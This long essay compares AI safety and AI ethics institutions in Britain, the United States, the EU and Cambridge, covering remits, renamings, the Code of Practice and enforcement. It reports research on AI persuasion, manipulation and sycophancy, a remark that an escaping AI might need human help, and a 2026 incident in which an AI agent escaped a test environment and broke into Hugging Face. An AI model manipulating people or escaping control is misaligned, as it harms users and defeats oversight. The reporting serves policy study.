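In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* set out six areas of risk. Four were cyberattacks, science that could also be used to make weapons, crime, and autonomous systems. The other two involved social research. The Human Influence team studies how AI might persuade, deceive or manipulate people, and how people become attached to it. Societal Resilience, a new activity that year, examines what happens as businesses, public services and individuals adopt AI.

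A comparison with the 2023 remit shows which questions survived.

| Societal impact in the 2023 remit | Place in the 2025 agenda |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | A main subject of Human Influence |
| Psychological effects | Human Influence studies emotional bonds and wellbeing |
| Democracy and trust in institutions | Partly covered by research on political influence and on the mass spread of AI-generated content |
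| Privacy | Mainly the risk of AI tricking people into revealing personal information |
| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | No stated research aim |

Societal Resilience's methods are closer to AI ethics than the other team's, because it planned interviews, case studies and field observation as well as measurement. It prioritises settings where people may encounter AI without being able to control or consent to it, a familiar concern among researchers who study automated decisions. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* listed the team's first four subjects: overreliance on AI in critical services such as power grids, emotional dependence, fraud, and instability in financial markets. The team also wanted to monitor AI in education, healthcare and justice. Research on those services could easily bring the team back to discrimination, which the agenda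 does not mention.

The Human Influence team has run some of the institute's largest experiments. Anna Gausen, a member of the team, summarised trials with almost 100,000 participants in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk to alignment researchers in December 2025. Like Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Gausen argued that testing a model on its own cannot show how it affects people. The team therefore relies on randomised trials, which randomly assign each person a version of an AI system to use.

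The largest trial, on political persuasion, involved 77,000 people and appeared in *Science*. Larger models were more persuasive. In the talk, Gausen put the increase with frontier models at 12 to 16 percentage points but did not specify the baseline. Further training could also make small, openly available models as persuasive as frontier ones, so a rule that covered only the biggest companies' models would miss a campaign group that trained a small one.

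In another trial, 16,000 people played conversation games in which they had an incentive not to share secret information if they thought their partner was an AI. The AI systems were better than people at extracting the information. A third trial, led by Hannah Kirk, followed 3,500 people for a month. The researchers adjusted the models internally to make them more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, to test whether this trait caused later changes in people's feelings.

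Participants became more attached to models that sought a relationship moderately than to the most eager ones. Over time they wanted more of the AI's company while enjoying it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood at first but brought no lasting benefit. Gausen concluded that alignment training based on what people prefer in the moment may reward features that harm them later. The problem resembles the "social reward hacking" that Gabriel and colleagues described at Google DeepMind, but the institute had tested the effects on people.

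The team's work on flattery is more technical. In *Ask Don't Tell*, four researchers at the institute (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of engaging critically with what they say. They compared its responses to questions with its responses to statements, which varied in how certain the user sounded, whether they were in the first person, and whether they affirmed or denied something. For instance, a user might ask whether to leave a job, say that leaving might be sensible, or declare, "I am convinced that I should leave."

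Models were much more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and sycophancy increased when the user sounded more certain or phrased the statement in the first person. Dubois and colleagues also found that having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling it not to be sycophantic. The experiment complements the trials with people because it measured how models respond, not whether their flattery led anyone to make a bad decision.

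These studies suggest that the social scientists did not leave as a group when the government changed the institute's name. Summerfield was still publishing there in 2026 and co-wrote the sycophancy paper. In a job advert with a June deadline that year, the AI Security Institute was still recruiting for Human Influence and asked applicants to show an interest in AI's societal impacts. It sought people with backgrounds in subjects including psychology, cognitive science, computational social science and human–computer interaction. Some individuals may still have left, particularly those who wanted to study discrimination.

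The larger change was in the research questions. Early work had already emphasized how AI affects the person using it, and this became the main subject under the new name. Much of AI ethics concerns people on whom someone else uses AI, such as rejected tenants or defendants, who are hard to study in trials where volunteers talk to a chatbot.

The remaining questions are also easier to connect with AI safety. Gausen told the alignment researchers that influence over people plays a part in many other dangers, because an AI trying to escape control might need a person's help. The institute's agenda proposes using the team's expertise to understand how AI could trick people as part of a cyberattack. This is an exchange between disciplines, but in these examples social scientists mainly help answer safety and security questions.

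The security work is also much more prominent. From July to October 2026, the institute's posts dealt mainly with cyberattacks, biological tools, misbehaving agents and ways of testing them. The latest Human Influence post was on 8 June, when the team released a five-language test of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. Posts are only a rough guide to how the institute divides its time and money, since a large trial can take months and lead to a single post.

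### The American institute and Paul Christiano

The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency specialising in measurement and technical standards. In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed five people to the institute's leadership (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). They joined its director, Elizabeth Kelly, and chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi.

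Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety, had worked at OpenAI and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Rob Reich, a senior adviser, was a Stanford political scientist who writes about ethics and technology. Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, had researched technology and human rights before helping to run the White House's National AI Initiative Office. GovExec (2024) lists the other two as Adam Russell, an AI research director from the University of Southern California, and Mara Campbell, a Commerce Department official.

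Raimondo appointed an alignment researcher alongside specialists in ethics and human rights, but gave them different kinds of jobs. Christiano was in charge of AI safety, Reich was an adviser, and Latonero dealt with other countries. Such a leadership team could bring ethical concerns into its discussions even if its members did no research together.

A month earlier, NIST employees had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment, according to a VentureBeat report that cited at least two anonymous sources. Christiano had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible, and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. The employees feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that Raimondo's department had rushed the hiring through without telling staff.

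Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, called Christiano "extremely qualified" to test AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a task President Biden had given the institute. But he also sympathised with scientists whose agency was known for well-grounded measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical dangers. On this account, their objection was partly about what counts as good evidence, not only about an unpopular movement.

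It is unclear how serious the revolt was. After the appointment, Ars Technica found no NIST employee who had publicly announced that they were considering resigning, and the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing. The reports do not identify the objectors as AI ethics researchers, though VentureBeat connected their complaint with the wider argument that catastrophic risks distract from present ones. They objected before Christiano had started work, so the episode shows what some staff expected of an alignment researcher, not how the two groups behaved once they shared an office.

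A separate dispute concerned the consortium of outside organisations that NIST ran with the institute. One participant wrote in Tech Policy Press that they had asked for every working group to address bias and discrimination, because these affect testing, red-teaming and synthetic content. NIST did not take up the request, and the group on society and technology became one on safety and security. The participant recalled this as an early warning of what followed. This is one person's account, but it describes the same shift as in Britain.

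### New words under a new president

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Kelly resigned the next month. Nobody from the institute attended that month's international AI summit in Paris, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The administration was also planning large layoffs at NIST, which Fortune (2025) warned could be fatal to the institute because it was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. A former Commerce Department employee told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word "safety" would eventually leave the government knowing less about the most powerful models.

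EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful*, a copy of a Wired report, describes a new agreement that NIST sent to the consortium's members under the Trump administration. The agreement omitted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content comes from.

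NIST's agreement with its partners dropped the usual terms of both AI safety and AI ethics researchers, whereas the British government kept AI safety research under another name. The word "bias" remained, but with a different emphasis. Ethics researchers usually use it to mean that a system treats some groups worse than others, while the administration was concerned with the political opinions it believed developers were building into their models. The agreement shows what NIST wanted from its partners, but not what its own scientists stopped studying.

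In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test models for dangerous capabilities, and in July 2026 it and its British counterpart published an assessment of a Chinese model's cyber skills. Bias also returned as a subject when NIST reorganised the consortium in May 2026. NIST again left "safety" out of the name, but ANSI (2026), the American standards body, lists a task group on "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations". FedScoop counted six groups in all, including one on chemical and biological security.

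NIST was therefore inviting partners to work on both bias and catastrophic misuse a year after it had removed "fairness" from its agreement with them. The subject may have been easier to restore as a measurement problem than as a matter of justice. But the groups are made up of outside organisations that volunteer, and members of different groups need not meet.

The centre was in a poor state by then. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

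The centre's name changed again after Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which he considers more accurate, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Most AI developers use that term for a still hypothetical intelligence beyond human abilities. Some agencies kept saying "AI", but NIST adopted the new term, which is now the title of its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). The centre's present name is usually shortened to CAISSI.

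In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, and cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a White House official's explanation that the centre had coordinated poorly with the Commerce Department and should be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

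In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the American AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to the White House. According to the agency's story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), some critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

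### Answering to politicians

Companies have also closed, moved and renamed their teams, usually for commercial or organisational reasons. Microsoft wanted to release OpenAI's models quickly, and Google wanted responsibility staff closer to developers and then closer to one another. In government, the reason can be the wording itself, and a minister may drop "bias" because the subject is politically awkward, or "safety" because it sounds like regulation, even when the research causes no delay and costs little.

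The British government gave no such motive, but the timing gives reason to suspect it. Kyle renamed the institute in the same week that Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration, after Vice President JD Vance argued in a speech there that AI should be free from "ideological bias". Kyle's letter mentioned freedom of speech alongside bias, though freedom of speech had not been among the institute's four subjects for testing. His security reasons may still have been sincere, since the institute had been moving toward security for a year.

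Political control also makes changes easier to contest. Kyle had to explain the decision to a parliamentary committee and both Houses, so critics could compare the new remit with the one published in 2023. Members of Congress could ask why the American centre had gone quiet. By contrast, Microsoft told its ethics team about the closure in a video call, and the public learned the details from leaks. But neither parliamentary scrutiny nor questions from Congress reversed a decision. Informal reporting to the White House is also almost as hard for outsiders to follow as a company's internal arrangements.

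Government researchers, unlike those in companies, can publish unfavourable findings about AI without damaging their employer's product. The British institute, for example, sells no chatbot and has published evidence that AI companionship leaves people wanting more and enjoying it less. But it depends on companies for early access to their models, which is why Khlaaf wanted its tests kept apart from industry partnerships. In its advert, the institute promises researchers freedom "without product pressure", and the published trials suggest that this freedom has some value.

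That freedom lasts only as long as the government wants the research. Britain described its institute's remit in a policy paper, and Kyle could narrow it by letter. In the United States, a new president could remove the vocabulary of both fields within months. Neither change required a law. The European Union, by contrast, has given its AI Office legal responsibilities for both systemic risk and fundamental rights.

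## The EU AI Office: systemic risk and fundamental rights in one body

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 1 of the Act (reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory) lists protecting health, safety and fundamental rights among its purposes. Fundamental rights are those that EU law protects, such as non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. The AI Office therefore has a legal reason to employ both specialists in catastrophic risk and specialists in discrimination. But the Act does not settle how much attention each subject should get. This became a dispute when outside experts drafting detailed rules for the most advanced models dropped discrimination from the risks that companies must always assess.

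### One office, six units

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, not an independent agency. Under the decision that created it, it follows that department's annual plan (European Commission, 2024). Kroet (2024) reported that the Commission would form it by reorganising an existing unit under Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997. The Commission planned a staff of 140, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit.

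The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. The AI Safety unit identifies systemic risks from the most advanced models and ways to reduce them. The Regulation and Compliance unit contributes to investigations and sanctions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The other four are Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. Judging by their titles, they mostly promote the development and use of AI.

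The office has a team dedicated to the safety of frontier models, but no unit has fundamental rights in its title. Rights probably fall mainly to Regulation and Compliance, as one part of its broader legal work, because many of the Act's bans and restrictions exist to protect them.

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in AI Safety and 34 in Regulation and Compliance, according to a Commission official who spoke to Soares (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the safety unit's size as 36, while Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that it had more than 40 staff. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández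 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The Commission describes the AI Office's entire staff as technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrative assistants. Some of the lawyers and policy specialists may well have worked on discrimination, but the office seems to bring together engineers and lawyers more than safety researchers and social scientists like those in Microsoft's FATE group.

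### The legal meaning of systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to models with systemic risk, so a great deal depends on the definition. Article 3(65), in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, sets three conditions:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
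- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it.

The definition covers fundamental rights as well as safety, but harm to people's rights counts as a systemic risk only if it is also significant, able to spread, and specific to advanced capabilities.

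Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

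### How discrimination left the mandatory list

These duties are too general for an engineer to follow, so the Act provides for a Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the law. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing systemic risks, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce them. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance within companies. Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part.

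The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) listed six risks that companies "will treat" as systemic. One was large-scale discrimination, which the chairs defined as large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. This definition would have excluded a model that only occasionally produced a stereotype. The chairs also asked for comments on the criteria for deciding whether a risk is systemic.

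The second draft followed in December and the third in March 2025. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, the third draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one, leaving four compulsory risks. The list mattered because 16 of the 18 commitments in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applied only to providers of models with systemic risk.

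Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, kept the same four in the final text of July 2025.

| Risk in the first draft | Place in the final text |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory; now also covers accidents |
| Loss of control | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mandatory, as "harmful manipulation" |
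| Automated AI research | No separate place, but partly included in loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | An example to consider when looking for other risks |

Like discrimination, the use of AI to speed up AI research, a typical safety concern, lost its separate place. But the final definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models, so companies must still assess much of that risk. The definition of harmful manipulation comes closest to doing the same for discrimination, with a phrase about exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as race or sex. That phrase might cover a campaign that uses AI to deceive an ethnic minority, but not a model that underrates job applications from that minority.

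### What companies must still do about rights

The final text requires more on fundamental rights than the word "optional" suggests. A company that signs the Code must first list risks that might be systemic, drawing on five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. The examples it must use include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

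The company then considers whether each risk on its list meets the three legal conditions, how fast the harm could happen and how hard it would be to reverse. It also looks at possible causes, which Samwald and colleagues say include "discriminatory bias" and the number of people and businesses that use the model. Finally, the company decides which of the risks are systemic.

The company must treat the four mandatory risks as systemic, whatever it thinks of its own model. It must also consider the risk of discrimination, but may conclude that this does not meet the definition of systemic risk.

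If the company concludes that discrimination is a systemic risk, the Code requires it to describe how the harm might occur, test the model, estimate the risk and monitor the model after release. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and assess it again. The testers must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, which they might show with a doctorate or three years' work in the field. The company would therefore need to put engineers and discrimination specialists on the same evaluation team. It does not need such a team if it decides at the start that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

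### The argument over the Act's wording

The organisations that objected to the third draft thought its drafters had misread the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters treated a risk as systemic only if high-impact capabilities cause it. On that reading, discrimination does not count if less advanced models can cause it too. CDT thought this too narrow because the Act's explanatory text mentions harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.

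A group of organisations also complained in a joint letter to Virkkunen, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), that the draft reduced protections for fundamental rights to voluntary measures in an appendix, along with protections against child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. After the final text appeared, the human-rights organisation WITNESS complained in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the private sector's interests had come before civil society's requests for stronger protection of rights.

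The drafters explained their reading in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that the core of the definition is that a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They had therefore assumed that the strictest duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They feared that the computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, and wanted the Commission to make clear that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The statement is mainly about which companies the rules should cover and does not mention discrimination, but its reasoning also supports a short list of risks.

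The drafters have the better argument about the first condition. The Act requires a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and a harm is not specific to advanced models just because they can cause it. Employers were using biased hiring software long before today's models existed. If all discrimination counted as systemic, the requirement that a risk be "specific" would exclude little.

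The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, support their critics. Recital 110, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, gives the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" as an example of a systemic risk and includes a model's fairness among the factors that influence such risks. A model does not need to be at the frontier to produce discriminatory content, so the legislators apparently had a looser connection in mind. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, so Recital 110 cannot remove the word "specific". It does make it hard to argue that discrimination can never qualify as a systemic risk.

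The drafters' own list also fits poorly with their reading. Harmful manipulation is a mandatory item on it, yet the British AI Security Institute found in experiments that extra training can make small, openly available models as persuasive as frontier ones. If only risks unique to the most advanced models counted, manipulation might not qualify either. Some discrimination might qualify, for example if an advanced AI agent handled an employer's entire recruitment and worked out applicants' ethnicity or health from details that a simpler program would miss.

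The Act's wording therefore supports examining discrimination case by case, as the final Code roughly requires. The wording does not clearly support including discrimination automatically, as the first draft did, or presuming that it is never systemic. The stronger objection to the final Code is that it leaves the initial decision to the company that sells the model.

The Commission does not seem to have adopted the narrowest reading. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published when the Commission's powers took effect, listed "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four mandatory risks as examples of what providers must address. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, so the AI Office could still ask a company why it had left discrimination out.

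The dispute resembles the distraction argument between the two research communities, since both were about which harms should come first. But the chairs were outside experts and their critics belonged to other organisations, so the dispute is little evidence of how the AI Office's own safety and legal staff get on.

### Duties that start sixteen months apart

Providers of general-purpose models have had to follow the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

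The Act's duties for many "high-risk" AI systems were due to start on the same day. These systems are used in sensitive areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, where AI ethics researchers have found many of their best-known cases of bias. But an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices.

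The AI Office can therefore enforce the rules on frontier models sixteen months before anyone can enforce the main rules on AI in hiring. Britain removed bias from its institute's remit. EU law still covers discrimination, but the EU has delayed the duties most likely to reduce it.

The amendment also strengthened some protections. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This is useful because a company can't easily check whether its software treats ethnic groups equally without knowing people's ethnicity, which privacy law makes difficult to record. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The organisations that wrote to Virkkunen had wanted the Code to deal with these harms, and the ban deals with part of the problem.

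### A biased hiring tool

Suppose a small company builds a hiring tool on another company's general-purpose model, and employers use the tool to choose whom to interview. It recommends 30% of applicants overall, but only 18% of equally qualified applicants with foreign-sounding names. Who has to act depends on where the bias comes from, who built the tool and how widely employers use the model.

The company that made the model has some duties whatever its size. It must give the tool's maker documentation about the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. None of these duties limits how biased the model may be. But if the documentation is inadequate, the tool's maker can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how.

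If the model is among the most advanced, its provider must also assess systemic risks. A provider that has signed the Code has to consider discrimination when it compiles its list of risks. Bias in one tool a few employers use would probably not be systemic. The case for calling it systemic would be stronger if hundreds of employers used tools built on the same model, because the same applicants might then be rejected everywhere for the same reason. The provider could still argue that older software has the same fault and that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.

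The AI Office could challenge that conclusion. Its AI Safety unit would be the natural one to test the model and judge whether the risk was systemic, and Regulation and Compliance would contribute to an investigation and any fine. The two units would need each other most at this point. The safety unit would have to decide whether a pattern of rejections seriously harmed people's rights, which is partly a legal question, and the lawyers would have to understand whether the pattern came from the model or from how the tool's maker had used it.

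The hiring tool itself is a high-risk system. From December 2027, its maker will have to manage risks to applicants' rights, check relevant data for bias and make human oversight possible. Employers will also have to use the tool as instructed. Because the tool and the model come from different companies, a national authority, not the AI Office, will enforce these duties.

However, if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the hiring tool and its underlying model, the amendment gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for the tool, as the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. Regulation and Compliance would probably lead the case, since it would concern the rules on hiring and not the dangers of a frontier model.

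Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a system that it supervises directly, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. A rejected job applicant could therefore complain there about a hiring tool made by the developer of its underlying model, but not about one made by an independent company. Few applicants will know which model the tool uses. The high-risk duties do not apply to either kind of tool before December 2027, so until then the applicant would have to rely mainly on existing employment law, which forbids employers to discriminate.

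The national authorities may not be ready even then. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point for supervision, though the deadline was August 2025, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Act's broad definitions of AI and of high-risk systems could also create loopholes, according to *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), which FRA, the EU's rights agency, based on interviews with developers, sellers and users.

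### Enforcement and hiring so far

In July 2026, just before the AI Office received its powers, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This failure of control drew attention to the Office. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that it was also unclear whether the AI Office could punish OpenAI, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

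The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports his warning that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict a model, withdraw it or order a recall. Accounts of the first four months describe questions and warnings, but no fines or recalls.

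Most of the public pressure for faster enforcement has come from people worried about control and security. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, criticised enforcement after the hacking incidents. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks without ignoring biological risks and loss of control. This would be sensible for preventing a catastrophe, but it would give low priority to a biased hiring tool from a small company.

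Recruitment has been difficult from the start. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all the member states. The safety unit had no head then. In July 2025 the Code's chairs asked the Commission to expand the unit to 100 people and the whole staff working on the Act to 200. They recommended copying the British institute, which sought out specialists from AI companies and paid them well above normal government rates. They did not ask for more specialists in discrimination or other fundamental rights.

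A year later the safety unit was still well under half the size they wanted. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and it has not said how it would divide them between the units. The office has also gained a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose job includes supporting model testing. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it too.

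Some of the work on rights may end up elsewhere in the Commission. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface, a technology policy organisation, argues that this should be the main law for dealing with the risks that ChatGPT's design and use pose to fundamental rights, elections and children. The AI Act would still cover how OpenAI builds and trains the model.

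A different team in the Commission enforces the Digital Services Act. Uuk reports that Böswald wants that team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. The two teams would then have to compare dangers such as loss of control with harms such as discrimination for the same product. Companies can avoid that comparison under the Code by deciding that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

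## Cambridge: existential-risk and ethics centres in one university

The University of Cambridge doesn't sell AI models or enforce laws, so its researchers can argue about AI's dangers without delaying a product or deciding a case. It has had a centre that studies threats to human survival since 2012, and one that studies the nature, ethics and effects of AI since 2016. Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford wrote several of the best-known arguments for joining the AI safety and AI ethics agendas. But the same philosopher helped to found both Cambridge centres, so the university did not have to reconcile two estranged groups.

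### Two centres with a founder in common

The older one is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of the entire human species. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* names the founders as philosopher Huw Price, cosmologist Martin Rees and software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. CSER also studies engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and super-volcanoes, so only part of its work is AI safety.

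Price went on to lead the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) with Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning researcher. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, listed Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley as partners. Russell shares Bostrom's concern about losing control of superintelligent machines. CFI, which became Cambridge's main centre for AI ethics, therefore began partly as a project of people with typical safety concerns.

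The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in October 2016 with a ten-year grant of £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust (Price, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*). The announcement in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* promised research on both short-term and long-term questions. According to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, CFI was to bring together computer scientists, philosophers, social scientists and cognitive scientists.

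CFI's interests have since spread well into AI ethics. University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* lists algorithmic transparency, feminist AI, "AI-amplified injustice", automated warfare and machine consciousness among the centre's subjects. CFI and CSER have also run a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility.

### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

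On 21 November 2023 Cambridge brought CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. CHIA builds AI systems, including software that helps people with severe disabilities type with their eyes. Google was CHIA's first funding partner, according to Varsity, the student newspaper.

The institute's leaders described it as unusually harmonious. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, Stephen Cave, the philosopher who became the institute's director, said interdisciplinary thinking was "baked into every project we do". Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI, said academia could be riddled with tribalism but "we just don't have that". Peters's remark is weak evidence about relations between the centres, because it was mainly about CFI and was made on the day the university was advertising the new institute.

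The Institute for Technology and Humanity is a fairly loose arrangement. It calls itself an "umbrella structure" under which the centres continue their own work. In May 2026 it listed 53 people. Of the 27 people in its *Academic staff* list, the first fifteen alphabetically include eight from CFI, five from CHIA and two from CSER. Each has a post in only one centre, although Cave and Anna Korhonen, who leads CHIA, also direct the institute together. If the rest of the list is similar, most researchers work in the same institute but on different teams, and the existential-risk centre is the smallest of the three.

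All three centres were active in August 2026, but their funding looked less secure. CFI's tenth year ended in October 2026, and it is unclear what has replaced the Leverhulme grant. The university was asking philanthropists and companies to support CFI and inviting donations to CSER.

CSER has relied on donors who already worry about catastrophe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it more than $200,000 by June 2022. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* describes a $1 million grant and says earlier support from the same organisation paid for a five-year director's post. The historian Matthew Connelly took that post in July 2023, and the political scientist S.M. Amadae became director in March 2025. CFI's funder, the Leverhulme Trust, supports scholarship in general. If donors with a stake in one field replace it, CFI may find it harder to cover both safety and ethics.

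### Linking present and future problems

When these centres were new, researchers usually called the concerns of AI ethics "near-term" and those of AI safety "long-term". *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the two sides presentists and futurists and urged them to unite around their common interest in AI. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the divide itself a mistake. That paper came from inside both centres, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was then CSER's executive director.

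Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave each side a practical reason to follow the other's work. People worried about the distant future should care about present problems because today's policies, research directions and collaborations could greatly affect what happens later. If a government requires companies to let inspectors test hiring software for bias, it will have trained inspectors and a legal right of access, which would also be useful if a later system was at risk of escaping human control. People who study present problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

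However, a connection between two problems does not settle how much money or attention each should get, so the distraction argument still stands. The two reasons are also unequal. According to the first, work on present harms serves safety researchers' own goals. The second gives ethics researchers a set of forecasts, which they will value only if they trust the forecasters.

### Four dimensions in place of one divide

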